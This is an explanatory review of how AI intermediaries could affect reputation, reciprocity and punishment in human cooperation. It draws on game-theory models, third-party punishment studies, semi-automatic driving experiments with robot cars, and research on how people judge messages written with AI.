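# How AI intermediaries affect the mechanisms that sustain human cooperation

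## How reputation and punishment sustain cooperation among strangers

People often cooperate with strangers. They pay for goods before receiving them, hand in lost wallets and write honest reviews of restaurants they will never visit again. Biologists, economists and anthropologists attribute much of this cooperation to the fact that people watch how others behave, talk about it and respond. A good reputation brings help from others, and people who behave badly risk losing that help or being punished.

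Many of these dealings now involve an AI intermediary, an AI system that stands between people and writes, decides, judges or enforces on someone's behalf. These systems draft apologies, choose offers, rate sellers and take down posts. They could weaken the older mechanisms of cooperation, strengthen them or leave them unchanged, depending on how those mechanisms work in detail. Most of what researchers know about how the mechanisms work comes from studies that don't involve AI.

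### Why repetition is not enough

Suppose one person can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b, with b larger than c. If two people each do this for the other, both come out ahead by b − c. If neither does, both get nothing. But if only one helps, the helper is down c and the other pockets the whole of b. Take c = 1 and b = 3. Mutual help is then worth 2 to each, mutual refusal 0, and a one-sided favour leaves the helper at −1 and the other at 3. Whatever the other person does, refusing saves the cost of 1, so two people who each look after themselves end up with 0 when they could have had 2. Any situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. (The two-person case is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory, and "defecting" is the usual word for refusing.)

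The simplest remedy is direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you can repay me, or refuse me, next time. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two people meet again. If two people keep helping each other, each can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w), while someone who cheats a reciprocator gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better choice if w is greater than c/b, which with the numbers above means a better than one-in-three chance of another meeting. Neighbours easily meet this condition, but a buyer in a foreign city does not, and *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) points out that repeat meetings are rare in large groups. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* notes that in any well-connected population of medium size or larger, even people who do meet again may have forgotten or misread what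 happened last time.

### How a good name comes to pay

Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, so someone who helps a stranger can be repaid by a third person they have never met. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as drawing on the collective memory of a group, rather than on one person's memory of another, as direct reciprocity does.

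A collective memory has to be maintained. Suppose Mara lends her ladder to a newcomer in the village. Somebody has to see her do it, or see the ladder against the newcomer's wall. They have to credit the loan to Mara and not to her brother, who owns a similar ladder, and judge it by some rule about what counts as decent behaviour. Their verdict has to reach people who were not there. When Mara needs a favour, the person she asks has to act on what they have heard. If any of these steps fails, Mara has given up c and got nothing in return.

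Reputations spread mostly through gossip. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes gossip as the way people learn reputations when they have no direct experience, but also as the weak point, because people lie about rivals, mishear, and pass on garbled versions in good faith. Listeners have some defences. The review cites evidence that they give more credit to a story they hear from several independent sources, and that they consider the gossiper's relationship to the person being discussed.

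Most models of indirect reciprocity assume, without explaining why, that people gossip truthfully. Odouard and Price dropped this assumption in two models. In the first, agents play a prisoner's dilemma and then each marks the other with a 0 or a 1 for the next partner to see. Honest marking does not last, because a mark affects only the other agent's future and agents gain nothing by being accurate. In the second, third parties watch the interaction and judge the marking too, so an agent who lies or stays silent gets a bad mark and loses help later. Honesty and cooperation then sustain each other, provided that agents also make occasional mistakes and follow a norm that rewards the conduct it prescribes. Without mistakes, everyone behaves identically and the population loses its readiness for cheats.

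How much information does all this need? There is a simple answer for a simple model. Let q be the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, which means that they give unknown people the benefit of the doubt. Two cooperators who meet earn b − c each. A defector who meets a cooperator escapes detection with probability 1 − q, and so earns (1 − q)b on average. These are the payoffs that *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* lists for indirect reciprocity, and cooperation holds its ground when the first is larger than the second:

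b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

This condition has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, with the probability of knowing someone's reputation in place of the probability of a second meeting. With c = 1 and b = 3, q has to be above 1/3. At q = 0.5, a cooperator among cooperators earns 2 and a defector earns 1.5. If an intermediary halves the flow of information and q drops to 0.25, the defector's expected earnings rise to 2.25, so defecting becomes the better choice even though people's motives and the values of b and c have not changed. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate q in any real community or the effect of any AI system on it.

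The condition describes only whether defectors can spread among people who already cooperate. It doesn't explain how cooperation starts, since a lone cooperator among defectors loses (1 − q)c at every meeting. At q = 0.5, with the same costs and benefits, cooperators overtake defectors only once they make up more than half the population. The condition also assumes that every known reputation is correct. Still, the threshold matters for interpreting experiments, because a modest loss of information can be harmless in one setting and ruin cooperation in another. In this example, cooperation would survive a fall in q from 0.9 to 0.6, but a much smaller fall, from 0.36 to 0.31, would let defectors spread.

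### Judging an act means knowing whom it was done to

An assessment rule is the rule by which an observer marks someone good or bad after seeing how they acted and towards whom. The simplest is image scoring: helping is good, refusing is bad, and the recipient's identity makes no difference. Standing and stern judging both take the recipient into account. Odouard and Price set the three side by side, and in words their comparison comes to this:

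| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a person in good repute | good | good | good |
| Refused a person in good repute | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a person in bad repute | good | good | bad |
| Refused a person in bad repute | bad | good | good |

Image scoring fails in the last row. Suppose Mara turns away a man who has cheated half the village. Refusing to help cheats is what punishes cheating, yet observers who use image scoring will think less of her for it. She would do better to lend him the ladder and protect her reputation, and if everyone reasons that way, the cheat always gets help. Under stern judging, she earns a good reputation by refusing him and a bad one by helping.

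Stern judging requires more information than image scoring. When Mara refuses to help the man at the gate, an image scorer only needs to know that she refused, but a stern judge also has to know who he was and what people thought of him. The judge may not know this even if Mara did. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, note that earlier studies had allowed for donors who don't know a recipient's reputation but had overlooked observers who don't know it.

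*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) tested whether stern judging justifies its extra complexity by simulating 64 tribes of 64 individuals. Each tribe used one of 256 possible assessment rules, the most elaborate of which depended on the donor's action and both parties' reputations. Within a tribe, individuals copied the strategies of those who had earned more. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the losing tribe's rule shifted towards the winner's. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each value of b, recording the last 1,000 of 10,000 generations in each run. Stern judging did best under every form of conflict they used, and in a separate comparison image scoring did considerably worse than the other rules they tried. Their explanation is that stern judging is never ambiguous, since every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and that a person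 in disgrace can recover with a single good act.

The result is robust within the simulation's assumptions, but these are more generous than the conditions in any village or online marketplace. Observers misjudge one act in a thousand, their verdicts reach the whole tribe without error, and everyone in the tribe applies the same rule. It is unclear whether more detailed records would help. Pacheco and colleagues cite a finding from electronic trade that publishing a seller's detailed history did no more for cooperation than publishing the latest rating.

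Assessment in these tribes is public, meaning that all observers share one opinion of each person. When assessment is private, each observer forms their own opinion, and two observers who disagree about the man at the gate will then disagree about Mara.

### Punishment by people who were not harmed

Reputation works best where people can keep track of one another. In *New Study Eyes Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), the anthropologist Richard McElreath said that a small town in Kansas can probably rely on everyone knowing everyone else, while residents of New York City need something that works without reliable reputations, such as punishment. Victims can punish some violations themselves. But many violations hurt nobody in particular, or hurt someone too weak to respond, and norms against these depend on third-party punishment, in which someone who was not harmed gives something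 up to punish the wrongdoer.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, tested whether people will spend their own money to punish unfairness toward a stranger when they have nothing to gain. In the first of these well-known experiments, with students in Zurich, one player held 100 points and could give up to half of them to a second player who had none. A third player held 50 points and could spend them on punishment, with each point spent taking 3 from the first player. Everyone was anonymous and played once, so punishing could not build a reputation or change how a future partner behaved. The instructions avoided the word "punish". A selfish third player would keep all 50 points, but about 60% of third players paid to punish at each level of giving below half, and they punished meaner splits more heavily. A first player who gave nothing lost 42 points on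 average.

That left the miser with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 that an equal split would have brought. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared punishment by victims and bystanders in a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gained a player 10 points. Victims who could punish a defector took away about 25 points, so defecting led to a net loss. A single bystander took about 9 points from someone who had defected on a cooperator, which left the defector slightly ahead. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that enforcing the norm would take more than one bystander, and added that several are often present in real life.

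Bystanders also took the partner's behavior into account. In one version, 46% of them punished a player who had defected on a cooperator, but only 21% punished a player whose partner had also defected. This suggests that people judge a defection partly by whom it was done to. It is not quite stern judging, because the bystanders had no reputation to consult and were responding to the partner's move in that round.

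Zurich students are an unusual sample from which to generalise about humanity. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran a similar game in 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities on Colombia's Pacific coast and townspeople in Missouri. They tested 1,762 adults across this game and a related bargaining game. The sum to divide was a day's local wage, and the bystander received half a day's wage and could give up a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the divider. Overall, two-thirds of bystanders punished a divider who gave nothing, but the share ranged from around 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza to over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, punishment became less frequent as the split approached equality.

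Henrich and colleagues also found that populations that punished more gave more in a separate game where nobody could punish. This fits the idea that punishment and generosity evolved together, but a correlation across so few populations cannot show which came first, or whether something else produced both. A later analysis, *More altruistic punishment in larger societies*, reports that people in larger and more complex societies punish significantly more as third parties than people in small ones, which is consistent with McElreath's contrast between Kansas and New York.

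Researchers disagree about whether people behave this way outside paid games. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded 3,961 passages of ethnography from 60 mostly nonindustrial societies and found third-party punishment in about 94% of them, compared with about 67% for retaliation by victims. The 94% figure uses their broadest category, which includes punishment by institutions, so ordinary bystanders may not punish in all of these societies. The Mentawai of Indonesia are a clear counterexample. Singh and Garfield (2022) found that penalties there served more to repair the relationship between two parties than to enforce a norm. IAST's summary of the study, *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?*, reports that third parties, especially shamans and elders, made up about three-quarters of the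 non-governmental mediators, but that when an offender refused to pay and punishment followed, the victim always imposed it. Researchers have found some willingness to punish on behalf of others wherever they have run the games, but communities differ greatly in how they use it, and in some the bystander's main role is to calm the dispute.

### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing takes time and money and sometimes leads to injury, but the whole group benefits from it. This creates a second dilemma, because people can cooperate, leave the punishing to others, and still enjoy the orderly community it produces. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how this behavior, called second-order free riding, undermines cooperation. Cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually displace them, until too few punishers remain to deter ordinary free riders, who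 then return.

One solution is a norm about punishing. The anthropologist Sarah Mathew studied such norms among the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya with no central authority to police them. Turkana men raid neighbouring groups for cattle in parties of a few hundred, and each man has about a 1% risk of dying per raid. A man who hangs back is safer and still benefits from the victory. Cowards face criticism, and sometimes their age-mates beat or fine them. Age-mates are men born within a few years of one another who herd and raid together.

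Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man act cowardly on a raid. She varied what the warrior did next and asked whether he had done wrong and whether they would criticise him, punish him or refuse him help. People disapproved far more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished the coward appropriately, and still more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to call a punishment wrongful if the punisher had acted alone without consulting anyone, or came from outside the group responsible for punishing. People disapproved more of retaliation against a deserved punishment than against an undeserved one.

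So the Turkana judge punishers as well as cowards, and people avoid censure only by punishing in moderation, with others, when their own group has the duty. The evidence is limited to opinions about fictional men, and Mathew came across no report of anyone directly sanctioning a real non-punisher. She suggests that clear cases may be rare or hard to spot, or that milder consequences are enough because joining in a collective punishment is much less demanding than facing enemy warriors. The second explanation is more interesting because, if each further layer of enforcement is easier to comply with than the last, a community does not need an endless chain of punishers watching punishers.

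People's willingness to punish also depends on what they believe others are doing. In *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020), 999 participants played a prisoner's dilemma and stated how harshly they would punish a defecting partner, given various levels of cooperation or of punishment among earlier players. Many adjusted their punishment to what the earlier players had done, even though those players had no effect on anybody's earnings. One common type of participant raised their punishment from 1.6 points when almost nobody in the earlier group had cooperated to 6.3 when almost everybody had. Another type raised their punishment from 0.8 to 6.5 points as the earlier group's punishment went from none to the maximum.

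The researchers then built these types into a model. When mistakes are very rare and each type acts once it believes that more than half the others do, cooperation prevails in the long run if the share of unconditional punishers plus half the share of conditional ones exceeds one half. A population with 30% unconditional punishers and no conditional ones falls short, but adding 50% conditional punishers raises the sum to 55%. Conditional punishers need to see cooperation or punishment before they act, so enforcement, like reputation, depends on visible conduct.

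Communities can also organise punishment so that the burden doesn't fall on individuals. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes a range of arrangements, from any punishment by third parties to something like a modern tenancy agreement, where organised bodies enforce known penalties and the public shares the expense.

None of this explains why a community would have useful norms about punishment rather than useless or cruel ones. One proposed answer is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them do better than other groups. A group whose norms bring more men to a raid, or keep the irrigation ditches clear, may win conflicts, attract newcomers or find its neighbours copying it. Pacheco and colleagues built such a process into the tribes in their model. In *The cultural evolution of cooperative norms*, Mathew (2021) cites field evidence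 from four neighbouring herding groups in Kenya, where the scale of cooperation corresponds to the pattern of cultural differences between groups.

Cultural group selection has critics, partly because "group selection" suggests people sacrificing themselves for the tribe, though the cultural version usually requires less sacrifice. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains that once punishment backs a norm, following it is in a person's own interest, and competition between groups only has to favour some such norms over others. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues instead that even modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without competition between groups, because the punisher also benefits when a free rider starts to work. On either account, norms adapt by trial and error among people who can see one another's conduct. *Machine culture*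 (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines now alter every part of cultural evolution: which practices arise, how they pass from person to person, and which ones people keep.

### Where AI can enter

An AI intermediary can affect reputation and punishment by changing what people observe. When software smooths out a person's conduct or writes their words, onlookers see the result but less of the choice behind it, which lowers q, the probability of knowing someone's reputation. A system that records conduct and reports it accurately would raise q.

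An AI intermediary can change whom people hold responsible for an act. If an AI agent refuses a request, people might hold the refusal against its owner, its developer, the agent itself or nobody. Reputation can only discourage someone from acting uncooperatively if others attribute the act to them.

An AI intermediary can change how people judge Mara's refusal to help. A system that rates or summarises behaviour applies an assessment rule even if nobody chose one. If its summary leaves out whom she refused, readers who would have used stern judging, which takes the recipient's reputation into account, can only use image scoring, which considers only whether she helped.

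Finally, an AI intermediary can shift the burden of enforcement. Automated penalties would spare bystanders from punishing, which they are tempted to leave to others. But people who punish only when they see others do so might no longer see anyone punish. The Turkana answers also give some reason to doubt that a community would accept a penalty from an enforcer that consulted nobody and belonged to no group with the duty to punish.

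## Driving assistance and the habit of taking turns

Two drivers who meet every morning on a single-lane road can take turns pulling over. This is direct reciprocity, which needs neither gossip nor punishment but works only if each driver notices that the other has given way. Many cars can now brake or steer around an obstacle without the driver. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how this kind of assistance affects turn-taking.

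The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and put them in pairs. Each person steered a palm-sized robot car over the internet, watching through a camera on the car, while their partner drove towards them on the same narrow road. In each of ten rounds, a driver earned $1.50 minus about 5 cents for every second they took to reach the far end, or nothing if they crashed or took longer than 30 seconds. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, so drivers who pulled off to give way lost money through the delay.

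The main experiment had 120 pairs of drivers in four groups. Manual drivers got only a warning when the cars came close. With automatic braking, the car also stopped once at a fixed distance from the other car. With automatic steering, it swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not. In the fourth group, which had both, the car stopped once and, if the driver kept going, slowed sharply and swerved. Half the pairs in each group could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the partner saw only while the cars faced each other. This made eight combinations of 15 pairs each. Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it.

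A car that reacts to distance by a fixed rule is AI only in a loose sense. It is relevant here because its steering makes a choice on one person's behalf that affects another person.

### How automatic steering changes the game

Game theorists call this situation chicken. Let b now stand for the value of a clear run down the road, c for the cost of swerving by hand, and c* for the cost when the car swerves automatically. Take b = 10, c = 4 and c* = 3. In the group with both systems, the researchers made the automatic swerve more expensive than the manual one, so take c* = 5 there. These numbers are only illustrative. Your payoff in a round is then:

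| You | The other driver | Manual | Automatic steering | Braking and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Goes straight | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Go straight | Swerves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swerve | Goes straight | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Swerve | Swerves | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the manual column, your best move is to go straight if the other driver will swerve, and to swerve if they won't. Two drivers who always swerve each get 6 a round, while two who take turns going straight each alternate between 10 and 6, an average of 8.

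Automatic steering changes only the payoff when both drivers go straight, raising it from 0 to 7. Going straight is now better whatever the other driver does, since it gives 7 rather than 6 if the other goes straight and 10 rather than 6 if the other swerves. If both drivers therefore go straight, their cars both swerve and each driver gets 7, although they would still average 8 by taking turns.

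Shirado and colleagues describe the changed game as a prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't fit their own payoff table. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection, but here two drivers who both swerve get 6 each and two who both go straight get 7 each. A larger c* doesn't fix this, because the two outcomes are equal only when c* equals c, and beyond that point going straight is no longer always the better choice. The changed game does resemble a prisoner's dilemma in that one option is always better for the individual.

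The game is still a social dilemma over several rounds if cooperating means taking turns rather than swerving every time. A driver who takes turns loses 1 when it is her turn to swerve (6 instead of 7) and gains 3 in the next round (10 instead of 7). Taking turns is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is above one in three.

Taking turns must also pay more than letting both cars swerve, which depends on c*. Taking turns averages b − c/2 and going straight yields b − c*, so taking turns pays more only if c* is more than half of c. With c* = 1, both drivers would get 9 by going straight and would have no financial reason to take turns. The real players seem to have been in a similar position. Those with automatic steering earned more than any other group, and more than the players in other groups who took turns. Among pairs who could send messages, players with automatic steering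 averaged $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 for manual drivers.

So automatic steering did not reduce these players' earnings. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a 14.7% surcharge that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate, but the researchers assigned players to groups, so nobody chose to pay it. However, earnings may not reflect everything the players valued. In a survey after the game, players were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings.

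### What the drivers did

The researchers counted a round as a reciprocal turn if one driver gave way as part of a sequence in which the two alternated. The shares of all rounds were:

| | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each figure comes from 150 rounds, so 5.3% is eight rounds and 24.7% is 37. The messages had the clearest effect. Two stock phrases increased turn-taking more than fourfold among manual drivers but did not increase it among drivers with automatic steering.

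The evidence that braking assistance helped is weaker. Without messages, it made people more likely to give way, raising the share of rounds in which just one driver did so from 34.6% to 48.6%. It is less certain that it made their partners more likely to return the favour, because the increase in reciprocal turns was too small to distinguish from chance.

Manual drivers without messages crashed in 10.7% of rounds, and automatic steering reduced crashes significantly. Some crashes still happened because a driver could leave the road and then swerve back into the side of the other car. Considering both money and safety, a person choosing equipment for their own car would have good reason to choose automatic steering.

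To take turns, one driver must first give way, early and slowly enough for the other to notice, and the other must then go through. Automatic steering interfered with both steps. Manual drivers without messages had left the road before the warning in 30.3% of cases. Drivers with automatic steering had done so in only 3%, and in 88.3% they left the swerve to the car. They also drove faster, so even an early swerve often came too late for the other driver to benefit. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, by Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues including Shirado, uses a mathematical model to describe a related danger. When engineers design a machine to be safe even in the worst case, people may exploit its caution by behaving more aggressively, which increases the risk for everyone.

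The second step is for the other driver to return the favour in the next round, and messages helped with this. Manual drivers sent at least one message 42.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for drivers with automatic steering. Many of those messages didn't arrive because the cars had already passed each other. One driver sent a message and the other received it in only 5.3% of cases.

Shirado and colleagues also scored each driver's behaviour on a scale from selfish to altruistic. Purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% of the time with manual control to 79.3% with automatic steering. Part of this rise comes from the scoring. The researchers reasonably gave drivers no credit for the car's own swerves, because the drivers had not meant them as favours. Anyone who relied on the automatic steering was therefore likely to score as selfish. The trajectories and the missing messages are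 better evidence than these scores.

### After the steering was switched off

The remaining 60 people took part in a supplementary experiment in which everyone could send messages. The assistance changed after the fifth round, and the researchers told both drivers about the change. Fifteen pairs began with manual driving and then got automatic steering. They adapted almost at once, giving way less, driving faster and sending fewer messages.

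The other 15 pairs began with automatic steering and lost it. One-sided concessions were then not measurably more common than the researchers would have expected had the steering stayed on (P = 0.826), and neither driving nor messaging changed significantly. If people simply responded to payoffs, they should have started giving way again, since going straight could now end in a crash. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect of automatic steering persists after it is removed, and that recovery may take time and effort.

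That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat further than the test supports. With 15 pairs and five rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a modest recovery. More importantly, these pairs had never taken turns with each other, so they had no habit to recover. The experiment found that pairs who start with automatic steering are slow to develop turn-taking once the steering is removed. Testing whether assistance permanently destroys an existing habit would have required pairs who drove manually, then with automatic steering, then manually again.

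### Robot cars and virtual cars

In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the result depends on people knowing that the cars are real. They studied 240 people in 120 pairs. Half drove the robot cars and half drove nearly identical virtual cars in a computer-generated landscape, with or without automatic steering and with or without messages.

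Without steering assistance, drivers crashed less often with real cars than with virtual ones, both when they could not send messages (11.3% of rounds against 18.7%) and when they could (10.7% against 22.7%). They took turns less often with real cars than with virtual ones when they could not send messages (4.7% of rounds against 15.3%), but more often when they could (24.7% against 17.3%). With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting, with or without messages, and crashes fell sharply.

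The player comments that the researchers selected fit these figures. One driver with automatic steering said they aimed for the biggest possible bonus and weren't really concerned about the other driver. A driver without it said they treated the game like real life, let the other car go ahead, and ended up taking turns.

The later paper may share many of its robot-car sessions with the 2023 paper, which would make it less of an independent replication than it looks. Its rates for the robot cars are almost the same as those from 2023, and it cites a study plan that the researchers registered in 2022 alongside a separate 2023 plan for the virtual cars. The virtual-car results are the new evidence. They extend the main finding to a second setting and show that people can take turns fairly often without any messages, which makes the complete absence of turn-taking under automatic steering more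 striking. The main analysis appears to treat all 1,200 rounds as separate observations, although each pair played ten of them, so the statistics deserve some caution.

### Supporting a decision and replacing it

Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference between automatic braking and automatic steering to their effects on the driver's decision. Automatic braking supports the decision by stopping the car and giving the driver more time, but somebody still has to choose to give way. Automatic steering replaces that decision, because the car will swerve even if neither driver concedes. Since nobody chose the swerve, the other driver has no favour to return.

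But the steering also changed the payoffs. Going straight became the better choice in every case, which alone could explain why people stopped giving way. The researchers included the group with both systems to try to separate the two explanations. Its cars would still swerve automatically, but an automatic swerve now reduced a driver's payoff more than a manual one, so drivers again did best by taking turns.

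Without messages, drivers in this group gave way about as often as drivers with braking alone, and they often steered by hand. If replacing the driver's decision were enough to stop people giving way, they should have left everything to the car. The mere availability of automatic steering therefore can't have ended concessions in the steering-only group, and the payoffs probably did.

When manual drivers could send messages, the share of reciprocal turns rose from 5.3% to 24.7%, but it stayed at 5.3% in the group with both systems. Drivers in that group used the messages only 17.7% of the time, even though taking turns would have earned them more. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people who know they can't crash head-on no longer see the road as a problem they share with the other driver, and these results are the best evidence for that explanation.

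It does not rule out the payoffs as an explanation, though, because the payoffs with both systems had the same order as those for manual drivers but not the same size. In the table above, a manual driver who fails to coordinate gets 0, while a driver with both systems still gets 5. A manual driver does better by going straight only if the chance that the other will also go straight is below 40%. With both systems, that threshold rises to 80%. Drivers with both systems therefore have much less reason to yield or to send a message, even if they think about the problem as before. A cleaner test, which neither experiment included, would give drivers the same payoff for an automatic swerve as for the crash it prevents, so that only the source of the decision differed.

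The distinction is still useful if it separates assistance that leaves people with both a decision to make and a reason to consider each other from assistance that removes either one. In *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) uses "AI-powered individualism" to describe assisted people coordinating successfully without any willingness to do so, and proposes designing assistance around their relationship instead.

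### Beyond ten rounds

Playing ten rounds with one partner is more like driving in a quiet neighbourhood than on a motorway. Drivers on a busy road rarely meet the same person twice, so courtesy depends on norms about how to treat strangers, which the experiments did not examine. Both players in each pair also had the same equipment. Real traffic mixes assisted and unassisted cars, and a manual driver facing an assisted car that will always swerve is in a situation not covered by the table. A crash cost these players at most $1.50. Some forms of delegation also do not make people more selfish. People who program a vehicle in advance may be more cooperative than people at the wheel, according to Verdict's report on a study with 1,225 volunteers.

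The result could also change over time. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Gershon, Haus and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 drivers during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which handles part of the driving while the driver supervises. The drivers gradually learned the sequence of its attention warnings and found moments between them to do other things. An 18-minute session is too short to show this kind of adaptation, which might make drivers more dependent on assistance or better at working around it.

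The safety gain may not carry over to real roads either. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Cars with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist appeared to crash less, but the benefit was the same on slow roads, where the system does little. This suggests that something else about the cars or their drivers was responsible. The experiments tested emergency steering rather than partial automation, so the IIHS findings don't contradict them, but they are a reason not to assume that fewer collisions between robot cars mean fewer collisions on the road.

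## Messages written with AI as evidence of effort and character

Readers treat the effort that someone puts into an apology, a thank-you note or an application letter as a clue to that person's goodwill and character, but AI now removes most of that effort.

### Why effort is informative

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it is harder for people who lack the quality it signals. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, and later work applied it mostly to education, which can impress an employer even if the job doesn't require what the applicant studied. Letters can work the same way. A man who regrets breaking someone's ladder knows what he did and why it matters to the owner, so he can write an apology fairly easily. If he doesn't care, he has to work out what a sorry person would write, and he is less willing to make that effort.

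Suppose a good apology is worth 3 points to its writer because Mara will help him again. The effort of writing it takes away 1 point for a committed writer and 4 for an uncommitted one. The committed writer gains 2 points overall, so he writes, while the uncommitted one would lose 1 and doesn't. Mara can therefore conclude that anyone who writes is committed, even if the words are ordinary. This works whenever the reward outweighs the effort for a committed writer but not for an uncommitted one.

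Now let AI cut both costs to 0.2. Either man gains 2.8 by writing, so both write, and Mara learns nothing from the letter.

Mara will probably notice in time. If half of all writers are committed and she scales her help to the odds, a letter earns 1.5 instead of 3. Both men still write, since 1.5 is more than the 0.2 that a letter takes, and each ends up with 1.3. The uncommitted man gains, since he used to get nothing, but the committed man is worse off than before, when he got 2. Writing the letter himself would help him only if Mara could tell that he had.

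### Apologies with a label

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested what readers conclude when they know that AI helped write a message. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a short message. Depending on the group, John thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. Half the participants also saw a label stating that AI had helped write parts of the message. ChatGPT had written all the messages, and the text was the same with and without the label.

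In the first study, with 119 people, John either apologised or blamed the participant. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to write what John wrote. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of whether he is warm or cold. Without the label, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With it, both scored 0.50.

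The second study had 280 participants and used all four messages. These are the average ratings of John's warmth, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues argue that labelling a message as written with AI makes it weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is warm or cold. On their account, people assume that warm individuals find it easy to thank and apologise, and that cold ones find it easy to brag and blame, so a sender who needed help seems less clearly warm or cold. If people simply disapproved of anyone who uses AI, John's ratings should have dropped for all four messages.

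The evidence is much stronger for warm messages than for cold ones. The drops for thanks and apologies are large, but the rises for brags and blame are small and could be due to chance, as could the shift for blame in the first study. It is safer to conclude that a label takes away most of the credit for an apology than that it excuses an insult. Earlier work by Hohenstein and Jung, which Khadpe and colleagues cite, gives some support to the second conclusion. It found that when a conversation went badly, recipients who knew that AI had helped with the messages held the sender less responsible.

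Participants also explained why they thought John had used AI. About half the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 out of 145 were about bad character. They did rate him as less competent.

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found harsher judgments in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, which reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. The tasks included personal ones such as writing wedding vows. Participants thought worse of people who handed the work to AI, and of their motives. The review *Human 2.0?* suggests that people object less to AI than to outsourcing the effort, which could reconcile the two sets of results. Plenty of considerate people might want help with an awkward note about a neighbourhood event, so using AI for it reveals little about the sender. But most people expect a bride or groom to manage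 their vows without help, so using AI for them may look like a sign of not caring.

All of these are ratings, which cost the rater nothing. Whether people will also pay to retaliate against AI users is a separate question.

### Suggested replies without a label

Most messages carry no label, so readers have to guess whether the sender used AI tools, and they may overestimate how often people do. PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI assisted communication* reports that participants in a study by Purcell and colleagues rated the likelihood that other people would use such tools at about 71, and their own likelihood at about 40.

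Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had already separated actual use from suspected use. They studied a simpler kind of help, short suggested replies that a person can send with one tap. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers chatted for about seven minutes to agree on how their platform should handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly assigned each person an app with or without suggestions from Google's reply system, and nobody knew whether their partner's app offered them. Suggested replies made up about 14% of the messages.

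People whose partners actually used more AI-suggested replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. The researchers randomly assigned who got suggestions and hid them from the other person, which let them treat this as an effect of using the suggestions rather than of the kind of person who uses them.

By contrast, the more people suspected their partner of using AI suggestions, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. The link between suspicion and negative judgments is also only a correlation. Someone who gets curt, generic answers may dislike their partner first and then suspect a machine.

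Hohenstein and colleagues suggest that stock phrases make someone seem nicer because suggested replies tend to be cheerful. A second experiment with 291 pairs partly supports this explanation. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did, and the difference nearly vanished when the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts. But Google's suggestions did not make conversations measurably more positive than having no suggestions, so tone may not be the whole explanation.

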